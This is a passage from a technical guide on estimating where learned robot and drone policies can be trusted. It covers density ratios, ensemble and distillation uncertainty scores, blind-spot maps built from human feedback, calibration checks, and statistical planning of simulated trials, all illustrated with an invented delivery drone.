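A density model learns which inputs are common in the training data and gives unusual ones a low likelihood. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) used one in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* to choose among robot policies without running each one on the real robot. They trained 60 policies in simulation to grasp and lift a 4 cm cube, using 20 training settings that differed mostly in how they varied textures, lighting and cameras.

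The researchers ran each policy in its own training simulator and recorded the activations in one layer of its network. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a density made by adding several bell-shaped curves, to these activations. They then fed the same set of real observations to every policy and calculated the average log-likelihood of the resulting activations. A high value meant that the real scene resembled the policy's training scenes. Finally, they rescaled both this value and the policy's score in a separate simulation test to between 0 and 1, and multiplied them.

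To find the true ranking, the researchers had each policy attempt 49 grasps on the real robot and then repeated the evaluation, which took about 130 robot hours. Success rates ranged from 0% to 92% and averaged about 30%. They compared 225 rankings by varying the layer, the number of curves, the simulation test and the measure of success. The combined score matched the true ranking better than simulation alone in 87% of cases and better than the density score alone in 86%. The main results used 100 real observations, and sets of 64 and 704 gave similar results.

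The 225 rankings all involve the same 60 policies, one task and only visual changes, so they are much weaker evidence than 225 separate experiments. Adding the density score improved the correlation with the real ranking by 53% on average when the simulation test had no random variation, but by only 5% when it had heavy variation.

The likelihoods are also hard to compare between policies. Doubling every activation in a layer of 100 features and halving the weights that follow leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged, but lowers the log-likelihood by about 69. The combined score still worked in this experiment. However, it is a relative score for a whole policy, so it does not estimate a success rate or show which cells are unfamiliar.

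Newer simulators have reduced the need for such a score. *PolaRiS* (2025) rebuilds real scenes in simulation and reports that simulation ranks policies much as real trials do. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), which also uses reconstructed scenes, picked the better of two policies in 8 of 9 comparisons. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), simulation ranked five policies in the same order as real-robot trials did, but every policy scored higher in simulation. A simulator can therefore rank policies correctly but overestimate their success rates too much for an operator to rely on those rates.

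Li and colleagues also question the use of likelihood itself. In one of their examples, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar data gives an input at −2 the same low likelihood as one at +2, although the first is far more likely to be familiar. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, detects the unfamiliar inputs better because it ranks inputs by how far right they lie. The relevant quantity is how probable an input is under one distribution relative to the other.

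### A classifier that separates the two logs

A classifier can estimate that ratio directly if the developer has a sample of operating data. The developer pools the two logs and trains the classifier to predict which log each input came from. If π(x) is the predicted probability that input x came from operation, then the ratio of operating to training density is

r(x) = (N / M) × π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

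*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives this formula from Bayes' rule. The first factor corrects for the different sizes of the logs. For the drone, the gusty cell has 200 training and 30 operating episodes, so a perfect classifier would give π = 30/230, or 0.13. The formula then gives 10 × 0.13 / 0.87, which is 1.5, the same ratio as in the table. Unlike the table, the classifier works without bins. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies the idea to learned features, which makes it usable for images.

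An engineer can also use a classifier to see what has changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that this kind of classifier tended to help describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful. But it may separate the logs by an irrelevant difference, such as image compression, and it would then give every operating image a huge ratio. Inspecting the images it classifies most confidently is a sensible check for this.

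The estimates are least reliable when the two distributions lie far apart, which is when the developer most needs them. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) shows that they can be badly wrong in this case. In its example, exponentially more data brought only a linear reduction in error. The method in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) still has difficulty when the distributions barely overlap, but the paper suggests checking for this with a histogram of the log ratios, which takes little computation and shows extreme values when overlap is poor. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that ratios from a classifier can serve as weights after truncation. Truncation limits extreme values so that a few inputs don't dominate an average, but it does not supply the missing training data.

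The classifier is also trained only on the operating data in its sample. Li and colleagues found that adding an "unseen" class to an image classifier helped only when later unfamiliar images resembled the examples of that class. Similarly, a classifier trained on summer deliveries may be unreliable in snow.

### When there is no operating data yet

Before launch, the developer may have no record of the operating conditions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* recommends using real data for each parameter if possible, then a representative simulation, then a physically plausible distribution, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. The developer documents the choice and marks the parameter as undefined if none of these is available.

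Logs from a similar activity can stand in for real data, but they need correcting. Van delivery logs include rainy days, when the drone would stay on the ground, so the developer should remove those days before calculating shares. Customers may also order at different hours once drone delivery is available.

Experts find it easier to estimate the share of each condition than the share of every combination. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) therefore uses an algorithm to calculate the share of each cell from the overall share of each condition and a description of how the conditions depend on one another. If 40% of deliveries meet gusts and 30% take place at night, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. It would be 12% if wind and darkness were independent, and less if the wind tends to drop at night. Without knowing how they depend on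 each other, we can only say that the drone's covered fraction is between 70% and 100%.

Wiesbrock argues that even a rough model of the shares is better than none. When an expert is unsure of a share, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If the drone's operator expects 5% to 15% of deliveries to be in gusts at night, the covered fraction is between 85% and 95%. The developer would probably add training flights in those conditions at either end of the range, so they can wait until the first months of operation for a more precise figure.

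### Does coverage mean competence?

Distance from the training data seems to matter less to a policy's success once the gaps in coverage are small. Cowling compared success at ten ball positions with the distance to the nearest training position. After 12 demonstrations, the rank correlation was −0.53, so success tended to be lower at more distant positions. After 200, when every position had a training example within 11 mm, the correlation was +0.15. With only ten positions, chance could explain either figure.

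Other failures in the same experiment were unrelated to the ball's position. A policy called Diffusion Policy succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts because the arm almost never left its resting position. Many demonstrations began with the arm standing still, and the policy had apparently learned to keep it still. When Cowling cut those idle moments from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, although a coverage map of ball positions would have looked the same before and after the cut.

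Lighting, which the position map also left out, explained part of the problem. The tests took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. In brighter light, the arm started moving in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same versions of the policy in dim light. *Physical AI* adds that a policy can also perform poorly in familiar conditions because the demonstrations may contain errors or mix the styles of different operators. Success rates can therefore differ between conditions that have the same number of demonstrations.

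Unfamiliar conditions can also be harmless. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, having a person stand closer to the table than in training made almost no difference to one policy's success rate. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut that rate from about 65% to 10%, although a human observer would probably see the person as the bigger change.

Coverage still affects how well a policy performs. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compares a policy trained on 50 human demonstrations with one improved by reinforcement learning. They did about equally well in familiar conditions, but the reinforcement learning policy did worse when the researchers moved objects by several centimetres. A network of the original type, retrained on 50 of that policy's successful runs, also did worse than the policy trained on human demonstrations. The human demonstrations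 had covered a wider range of situations, which makes the data a more likely cause than the network.

A developer who treats every unfamiliar cell as dangerous will get many false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes methods that look only for changes in the inputs for the same reason. Measuring the harm from a change requires some knowledge of outcomes or an assumption that replaces it, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls the task impossible without further assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes raising an alarm only when the estimated risk rises too far above its normal level. For the drone, the empty cell is a reason to simulate night flights in gusts before launch, but the developer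 cannot predict the results from the count alone.

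## Mapping where the policy is uncertain or blind

The second part of the probability map uses a score from the policy's own networks, or from extra networks trained on the same data, because episode counts do not show what the policy learned. The developer feeds the networks observations from each cell and colours the cell by the average score. This works even for the empty cell of gusts at night, if the developer can simulate or record what the drone would observe there.

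### Disagreement between copies of a network

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task that differ only in their random starting weights. Training pulls the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, each network's answer still depends largely on its starting weights, so the answers tend to differ. Disagreement between the networks can therefore serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

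An ensemble of policies compares the actions that its members would take. An ensemble of value functions compares forecasts of how well the task will go. A value function estimates the total future reward from a given state, usually with later rewards counting for less. Krupani, Bryant and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Uses in Reinforcement Learning Both Training and Deployment*, a study by the US drone maker General Atomics, use the variance

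U(s, a) = var(Qₘ(s, a)),

where Qₘ(s, a) is network m's estimate of the value of taking action a in state s.

Suppose the invented drone earns 10 points for a successful delivery. Five networks might estimate the value of a calm flight at 9.0, 9.1, 9.1, 9.1 and 9.2, and of a flight in gusts at night at 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The variance is 0.004 for the calm flight and 5.2 for the gusty one. Doubling all the rewards would quadruple both variances, so a raw variance means little by itself. Krupani and colleagues rescale it using the mean and standard deviation of the variance over the stored training data, and suggest a limit of, for example, one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of the training states would exceed that limit, so a cell stands out only if well over 16% of its states do.

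The same paper acknowledges that the variance does not fully separate lack of data from chance variation. It recommends calculating uncertainty during flight instead of mapping it in advance, because there are usually too many states to map. Averaging over a few named cells avoids that problem but hides unusual states within a cell.

### An early comparison in video streaming

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to detect that a policy had left its training conditions. Their policy, Pensieve, chose the picture quality for each segment of a streamed video. When a signal indicated trouble several times in a row, a simple rule based on the amount of video already downloaded took over. The signals were:

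- **State novelty.** A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training data, classified recent network speeds as familiar or unfamiliar.
- **Policy disagreement.** Five policies each gave a probability for every action. The signal was the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each policy's probabilities and the average.
- **Value disagreement.** Five value functions forecast the rewards of a single policy. The signal was the sum of their distances from the average forecast.

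For both ensembles, the researchers discarded the two most extreme outputs and tracked how much the signal varied over the last five steps. They used six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four synthetic. Training on one set and testing on another gave 30 mismatched pairs. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that all three signals gave equal performance when training and test data matched.

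Used alone, Pensieve beat the simple rule in all six matched tests. In the mismatched tests it usually lost, and sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Each signal improved Pensieve's worst, mean and median results. State novelty improved the worst result and the mean the most, while value disagreement gave the highest single result. Policy disagreement did worst, with a mean below that of random choice.

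The researchers suggest that separately trained policies can settle on different good solutions. One drone may learn to pass trees on the left and another on the right, so they disagree even in familiar conditions. The threshold for disagreement then has to be set high, so real trouble can go undetected. Value functions that all predict the same policy's rewards avoid this problem.

State novelty may not work as well on a drone with a camera. Its input here was only a short series of means and standard deviations of network speed, and the researchers lengthened that series for the synthetic data because a short one worked poorly. State novelty was by far the fastest signal to train, taking under eight seconds compared with about four hours for each value function and eight for each policy.

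### Random network distillation and a score from 0 to 1

Random network distillation avoids the cost of an ensemble. It uses a target network g, which has random weights that never change, and a predictor network u, which learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training observations. With K outputs, the uncertainty of an observation x is the mean squared error

ε²(x) = (1/K) Σ (uᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x))².

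The error should be small for observations like those in training and larger elsewhere. The target's outputs are unrelated to the task, so the method measures how familiar an observation is, not how well the policy handles it.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that for infinitely wide networks, the expected error of random network distillation equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. In experiments with small networks, the two measures came closer as the networks grew wider. How they relate in networks of ordinary width, which learn features during training, is still an open question.

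In the same equations, the variance of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks depends on the training inputs but not on the values the networks learned to predict. If the drone had visited the same states but earned different rewards, the ensemble's disagreement would be the same. Disagreement in this case is another measure of coverage, so a developer should not count it as independent evidence that the policy is competent.

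Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, tried random network distillation on a simulated agent that pushes itself across a plane towards a goal. They found two faults in the method: the map of an untrained agent already showed low uncertainty in some areas, and the range of values depended on the random starting weights, which makes it hard to set a common threshold.

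Their alternative starts with two identical networks, a reference R and an evaluator E. The score for state s is

ρ(s) = d / (1 + d), where d = |R(s) − E(s)|.

The score is 0 when the outputs are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. Training keeps the reference fixed and adjusts the evaluator's weights to raise the score on training states and lower it on randomly generated ones. A penalty keeps the evaluator's weights close to the reference's.

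| Agent | Uncertainty from random network distillation | Score from the two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Low in some areas by accident | 0 everywhere |
| Trained | Lower towards the goal when measured on learned features, with no fixed range | High across the area of the training starts, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Yoshioka and Hashimoto trained the agent in an arena extending 400 units from the goal in each direction, then tested it from a grid of 441 starting points extending 700 units. Runs from points with higher scores reached the goal more often, and every run with a starting score above 0.5 succeeded. They also trained four agents, each on one quarter of the starting area, and let the agent with the highest score act at each step. The combined agents reached the goal from every tested start.

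An untrained agent scores zero by construction, because two identical networks always agree. The low scores outside the training area are better evidence, but the agent succeeded near the goal and failed far from it, so distance from the goal alone might have predicted success about as well. Yoshioka and Hashimoto call the score "reliability", but it is not a probability of success, because a score just above 0.5 corresponded to 100% success. They leave tests with noisy sensor data to future work.

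### Why a policy can be confident and wrong

None of these scores can distinguish two situations that give the agent the same observation, as in the earlier example of the mirrored camera image.

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car's inputs do not distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it drives on when it should pull over. If large white cars were common in training, the members of an ensemble will agree, the error from random network distillation will be small, and the two-network score will be high. More training in the same simulator cannot help, because the right action differs between two situations that look identical to the car.

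They define an observation o as a blind spot if some real state s produces o and the agent's action π(o) is unacceptable in s.

Uncertainty can also stay low when the inputs do differ. Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated warehouse vehicle among blue and dark red obstacles, then gave it green ones of other shapes. They used a variational autoencoder trained on the original scenes to score the uncertainty of the vehicle's final camera image in each of about 70 episodes. Some crashes had high scores and others had low ones, while very few crash-free episodes had high scores. A low-scoring crash may mean that the autoencoder missed the new obstacle, or that the policy performed poorly in a familiar scene.

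### A heatmap of blind spots from human feedback

Finding a blind spot takes someone who can perceive the difference that the agent cannot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this helper an oracle, which may be a person or a better-equipped agent. The oracle can give two kinds of feedback:

- **Corrections.** The agent acts while the oracle watches and steps in when an action is unacceptable.
- **Demonstrations.** The oracle acts, and the agent records whether it would have done the same.

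Corrections and demonstrations both give contradictory labels for a single observation. A self-driving car may pass 99 large white cars acceptably and then fail to pull over for an ambulance that it cannot distinguish from them. Under corrections, one "unacceptable" label proves a blind spot, but any number of "acceptable" labels cannot rule one out. Demonstrations add another kind of error, because the oracle may steer left where the agent would have steered right, and both actions may be fine.

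A majority vote handles such labels badly. It would mark a situation as safe if the agent had acted correctly nine times out of ten, as Matheson (2019) points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*. The researchers instead used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which combines unreliable labels. It assumes that each observation is either safe or a blind spot, and starts with a rough guess of which. From that guess it estimates how common blind spots are and how often each type of observation receives an "unacceptable" label. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each observation is a blind spot, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

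Suppose the algorithm estimates that 10% of observations are blind spots, and that demonstrations produce a mismatch in 30% of visits to a blind spot and 10% of visits to a safe observation. An observation with four mismatches in ten visits then has a 67% probability of being a blind spot, though a majority vote would label it safe. With one mismatch in ten, the probability is 3%. If the feedback came from corrections instead, one "unacceptable" label in ten visits would raise the probability to 100%, because safe observations never receive that label from corrections.

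These probabilities cover only the observations in the feedback. To extend them to other observations, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Because blind spots were rare, the researchers repeated the known examples of them in the training data. They used held-back data to set a threshold at which the predicted share of blind spots matched the estimated share. The forest can work only if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

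The result is what Matheson calls a type of "heat map", which gives each situation a probability of being a blind spot. A developer can average these probabilities over the observations in each cell of the probability map. But the probability of a blind spot differs from the probability of an error. If one in 10,000 large white vehicles is an ambulance, the observation "large white vehicle" is certainly a blind spot, yet the car makes an error in only one of 10,000 encounters. To forecast failures, the developer also needs to know how often the dangerous situation occurs.

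Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple games with a simulated oracle. In Catcher, the agent learned to catch falling fruit and then encountered bad fruit that it could not distinguish from good fruit. They scored the predicted blind spots with F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real blind spots found. A perfect score is 1. When the oracle objected only to serious mistakes, the F1 score on unvisited states was 0.52 for corrections and 0.15 to 0.27 for demonstrations. Labels from randomly chosen states gave 0.70 to 0.83, but putting a real car into random situations would be unsafe.

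Demonstrations did badly because a skilled player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations contain no data about the states where the agent would get into trouble. Corrections have a milder form of the same problem, since the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches the worst states. Results improved in both games when each "unacceptable" label was also applied to the states that would probably have followed.

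The second game was a version of Flappy Bird in which the bird had to fly low before copper pipes but could not tell copper from steel. The agent asked the oracle for help whenever the map predicted a blind spot.

| When the agent asked for help | Share of steps with a question | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | −316 |
| Blind spots learned from corrections | 14% | −125 |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations | 23% | −186 |
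| Blind spots learned from demonstrations, with mismatches reviewed | 5% | −373 |
| Always | 100% | 13 |

The map from corrections removed more than half of the loss with a modest number of questions, but the agent still did far worse than one that always asked. In the fourth row, the oracle had reviewed each mismatch and cleared those where the agent's action was acceptable. These labels were more accurate, but the agent asked too rarely and did worse than one that never asked. Real people would respond more slowly than the simulated oracle, and the researchers leave tests with people and with high-dimensional inputs to future work.

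### Weighting driving errors by uncertainty

Uncertainty may be more useful when combined with a measure of error. Developers of driving models often compare a model's steering with an expert driver's on recorded journeys. This test is safe and inexpensive, but most recorded driving is uneventful, so the average error is a poor measure of how the model performs in the few moments that matter. The test also does not measure how small errors build up once the model is driving.

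Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, therefore multiplied the error Lᵢ at each recorded moment i by a power of the model's uncertainty uᵢ:

weighted error = average of uᵢ^γ × Lᵢ.

The exponent γ controls how strongly uncertainty counts. The final measure is a weighted sum of several such errors. Monte Carlo dropout estimates uᵢ by switching off random parts of the network, repeating the prediction many times and taking the variance of the results.

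They compared this measure with the performance of 82 driving models in the CARLA simulator, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score multiplied the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Two measures that an earlier study had recommended had correlations of 0.56 and 0.22. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the weighted error's correlation from 0.69 to 0.80.

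The 82 models were variants of one design, including versions saved at different stages of training and versions deliberately weakened by dropout, so they are weaker evidence than 82 unrelated models would be. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 would run from about 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation may also be somewhat overstated if the researchers tuned the weights in the sum on the same models.

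The weighting seems to help mainly because it picks out moments that are difficult for any model of this kind. When Aich and colleagues applied one model's uncertainty weights to all the others, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that model had trained, so each model's own uncertainty was hardly needed.

The researchers also drove small real vehicles. In staged scenes with traffic lights and crossing toys, the weighted error correlated best with every measure of driving. On longer outdoor routes, the unweighted error predicted the driving score better. These correlations are across whole models, so a developer who wants a map would have to calculate the weighted error in each cell and check that it predicts failures there.

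### Checking the map against outcomes

To test any of these scores, the developer needs new episodes with known results. The flight-path trust map was not checked this way. Suppose the drone's developer converts the scores into predicted chances of failure, flies 400 new simulated deliveries, and sorts them by prediction into four bins of 100. For simplicity, every flight in a bin has the same prediction.

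| Bin | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 2 |
| 3 | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 5 |

The predictions rank the flights fairly well. If we pick one failed and one successful flight at random, the failed one has the higher prediction 76% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving them all would not change it.

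The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of flights in each bin. Here it is 5.5 percentage points, but with bins of this size even perfectly calibrated predictions would show an average gap of about 2.6 points by chance. Bin 3 is the clear problem, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 44% and excludes the predicted 20%. The intervals for the other three bins include their predicted values.

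A map that gave every flight a 23% chance of failure, the overall rate, would have no calibration gap but would not distinguish safe flights from risky ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish flights. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the result (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), so lower is better. The map in the table scores 0.153, and the constant prediction scores 0.177.

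How well a confidence score matches actual success also depends on when during an attempt the developer reads it. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave its chosen movements, and compared this with its success in 500 simulated attempts per set of tasks. The calibration error fell until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or rose again. A model may still give its next movement a high probability after the robot has failed beyond recovery. *CalVLA* (2026) describes the same problem after a missed grasp, and changes the model's training so that its confidence reflects the outcome. *VLAConf* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and directly estimates the probability that the current attempt will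 succeed.

If the ranking is good but the gaps are large, the developer can rescale the predictions. Platt scaling replaces a score c with 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β)), where α and β are fitted to known outcomes. With α above zero, this corrects the size of the predictions without changing their order. But Zollo and Zemel note that calibration remains difficult when conditions change, so a correction fitted in familiar cells may fail in the cells that most worry the developer.

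The developer should therefore keep at least one condition out of both the training and the rescaling. For example, they could fit the map on calm, gusty and dark flights, then simulate 100 flights in gusts at night. If the map predicts 20 failures there and 55 occur, the developer should also put little trust in its figures for other unfamiliar cells. Rotman and colleagues ran this kind of test with their 30 mismatched pairs. At least one held-out condition should be undetectable by the drone's sensors, such as an off-centre parcel. The scores will then hardly change at the start of a flight, and any rise in failures will show how much the map can miss.

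## Measuring success rates in a simulator, condition by condition

The developer builds the simulator map by running a set number of simulated episodes in each cell and recording the share that succeed. Measuring the simulator's error requires real trials.

### Fixing the plan before the first episode

The developer should write the test plan before running any episodes, starting with the definition of success. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), three researchers without an agreed definition watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, and two called the attempt a failure while the third called it a success. In a simulator, a program applies the definition, so it has to be exact. For the invented drone, success could mean that the parcel lands within 1 m of the target in under ten minutes and the drone touches nothing on the way. *RoboPRO* (2026), a set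 of simulated tests for robot arms, also checks for hazardous contact but measures it separately from success.

The plan also names one saved version of the policy. A developer who tests ten versions and maps the best one has chosen it partly because it was lucky in those tests. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which compares ways of encoding a robot's actions, avoids this by choosing each version for its accuracy on validation data. In one of its simulators, it then runs 300 episodes per task, 30 for each of ten seeds not used in training. A seed is a number that determines the simulator's random choices, such as where objects start.

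If the developer records the seeds, an engineer can usually replay a failed flight, and two policies can face identical situations. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) draws its random camera shifts before the evaluation and gives every method the same shifted views. The developer should also record the simulator's version, because an update to the physics engine could change the results. In a similar case outside simulation, described in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 real trials failed all 8 repeats from the same starting conditions after someone reorganised the lab.

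The developer also has to fix the number of episodes in advance. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn against running trials until enough of them succeed. Suppose the drone's true success rate in a cell is 80% and the developer hopes for at least 18 successes in 20. One set of 20 flights has a 21% chance of reaching that target. If the developer runs up to three sets and reports the first that reaches it, the chance rises to 50%.

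Finally, the developer logs how each failed episode ended, for example in a collision, a late arrival or a dropped parcel, because two cells with the same success rate may need different repairs.

### Where to place the episodes

With two conditions and 64 episodes, an eight-by-eight grid tests only eight values of each condition. Random sampling tests 64 values of each but leaves clumps and gaps. Latin hypercube sampling is a compromise between the two. *Intelligent sampling for surrogate modeling, hyperparameter optimization, and data analysis* (2023) traces it to W. J. Conover's work at Los Alamos in 1975. For N episodes, the developer divides the range of each condition into N equal intervals, picks one value from each interval, and then combines the values of different conditions at random, using each value once.

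This works for any number of episodes, unlike a full grid. *Surrogate-based optimisation of process systems to recover resources from wastewater* (2023) compares the methods for 64 points. Random sampling covers the space least evenly and a grid most evenly. Latin hypercube sampling falls in between, as do Sobol sequences, which are constructed to fill gaps. *Mulligan* (2026) uses Sobol points as starting states for robot trials so that the average success rate depends less on chance.

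Latin hypercube sampling covers each condition evenly, but not necessarily their combinations. If the developer spreads 100 episodes over a map of ten by ten cells this way, every row and every column gets ten episodes, but about 33 cells get none, compared with about 37 under random sampling. For a heatmap, the developer should therefore set the number of episodes per cell and use Latin hypercube sampling inside each cell. In the drone's gusty cell, sampling 20 episodes this way would divide the gusts from 5 to 12 m/s into intervals of 0.35 m/s and the parcel mass into intervals of 0.1 kg. If weak gusts are much more common in operation than strong ones, the gust intervals should be equally probable instead of equally wide.

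*RoboLab* (2026) tested general-purpose robot policies in simulation. Success stayed at 90–100% when the light's intensity changed by a factor of 500, but the policies often needed the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position. A reliability map of these policies would therefore need narrower bins for camera position than for light. A developer may also use earlier results to choose later episodes, which requires different methods.

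### What 20 episodes can show

The exact intervals given so far for success rates are Clopper–Pearson intervals. For k successes in n episodes, its 95% limits solve

P(X ≥ k | p_low) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ k | p_high) = 0.025,

where X is the number of successes that would occur by chance at the given true rate. For 18 successes in 20, this gives the earlier range of about 68% to 99%. A policy with a true rate of 68% would do this well only once in 40 tests, and one with a true rate of 99% would do this badly about as rarely.

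A developer who is concerned only that the true success rate may be too low can put the whole 5% at the lower end. If all n episodes succeed, this one-sided limit is 0.05^(1/n). For 20 successes in 20 episodes, it is 86%, slightly above the two-sided interval's lower limit of 83%, so the policy may still fail about one time in seven.

| Episodes in the cell | 95% interval if 90% succeed | One-sided 95% lower limit if all succeed |
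|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% to 99% | 86% |
| 50 | 78% to 97% | 94% |
| 100 | 82% to 95% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 99.7% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many episodes. The calculation assumes that episodes are independent, but Latin hypercube points are more evenly spread than independent ones, which usually makes the interval a little wider than it needs to be.

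### False alarms on a map of 100 cells

Suppose a map has 100 cells and the policy's true success rate is 95% in every one. With 20 episodes per cell, each cell has a 7.5% chance of scoring 85% or less, so on average seven or eight cells will. About 36 will score 100%. The map will seem to show strong and weak conditions, even though all the variation is due to chance.

A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but also hides real problems. The chance that at least one of the 100 cells scores 70% or less is about 3%. But a cell with a true rate of 80% would score that low only 20% of the time, so the developer would miss most weaknesses of that size.

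As with a worst-case projection, retesting the suspect cells is better. The developer runs 100 fresh episodes in every cell that scored 85% or less, and marks a cell as weak only if it scores 85% or less again. A cell with a true rate of 95% will almost never fail both tests, while a cell at 80% will fail both about 73% of the time. If all the cells are sound, the second round adds about 750 episodes to the original 2,000. The developer should calculate each retested cell's rate from the fresh episodes alone, because the cell was chosen for its poor first result.

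### Testing against a requirement

An operator may require a policy to meet a minimum success rate, such as 60%. Vincent and colleagues show how to test whether it does, using real trials of a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. No other objects had been on the table in training. The robot succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 trials with other objects in view, none of them red.

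The one-sided 95% lower limits were 0.035 and 0.641, so only the second setting meets a 60% requirement with 95% confidence. By the Clopper–Pearson calculation, a policy needs at least 37 successes in 50 trials, or 74%, to show at this confidence level that its true rate exceeds 60%. A policy with a true rate of 70% would reach 37 only about a third of the time. Getting fewer than 37 successes is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 60%, unless the result is as poor as 4 in 50, which has a two-sided interval of about 2% to 19%.

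The Clopper–Pearson limits for the two settings would be slightly lower, at 0.028 and 0.640. Vincent and colleagues get tighter limits by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, so the same 38 successes can give any limit from 0.640 to 0.662. For a map that other people will check, the Clopper–Pearson limit is easier to reproduce.

The researchers also tested their method in simulation, on five tasks with recoloured objects or surroundings. For each task they calculated 100 lower limits on the success rate, each from 40 episodes. The true rate was above the limit in 90% to 97% of cases, close to the intended 95%. The success rates were harder to predict. A green can on a beige floor greatly reduced one policy's success rate, while a blue cube hardly affected another's, and the researchers could not explain why.

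### A weak policy or an impossible task

A low success rate may mean that the policy is poor or that the task cannot be done. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for telling these apart. AIProbe creates varied tasks by Latin hypercube sampling and gives each one to both the agent and a planner. The planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator, backtracks when one leads to an unsafe state, and stops when it finds any safe route to the goal. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner succeeds where the agent fails, and to the task if the planner finds no route.

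Two of the test systems, Lava and ACAS Xu, have 10,000 tasks each but very different results. In Lava, the agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. ACAS Xu is a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

| System | Tasks with no safe route found | Agent failures where a route existed |
|---|---|---|
| Lava | 6,815 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 25 | 263 |

The Lava agent succeeded in only 32% of tasks because the rest had no solution, so more training would not have helped. In ACAS Xu, the agent caused nearly all the failures, although the paper is inconsistent about how many there were. Other tables list 54 and 483 failures for the same system.

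The method depends on the planner. In the game Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 tasks, leaving the failures on those tasks unexplained. For a simulated walking robot, the researchers could not separate the two causes because the physics engine did not always give the same result for the same actions. A drone simulator with random gusts has the same problem unless the developer fixes the random seed so that the gusts repeat. The planner can then find a route by trial and error that suits those particular gusts, which no real drone could know in advance. Such a route shows that the task is physically possible, but not that a policy with the drone's sensors could do it.

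Suppose the invented drone succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated flights in gusts at night, and a planner finds no safe route in 25 of the 40 failures. The policy therefore succeeded in 60 of the 75 flights that were possible, or 80%. The operator still loses 40 deliveries in 100, so the map should show the 60%, with the 80% beside it. More training can prevent at most 15 of the failures. Avoiding the other 25 would require a stronger drone or a narrower operating domain.

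### Failures too rare to count

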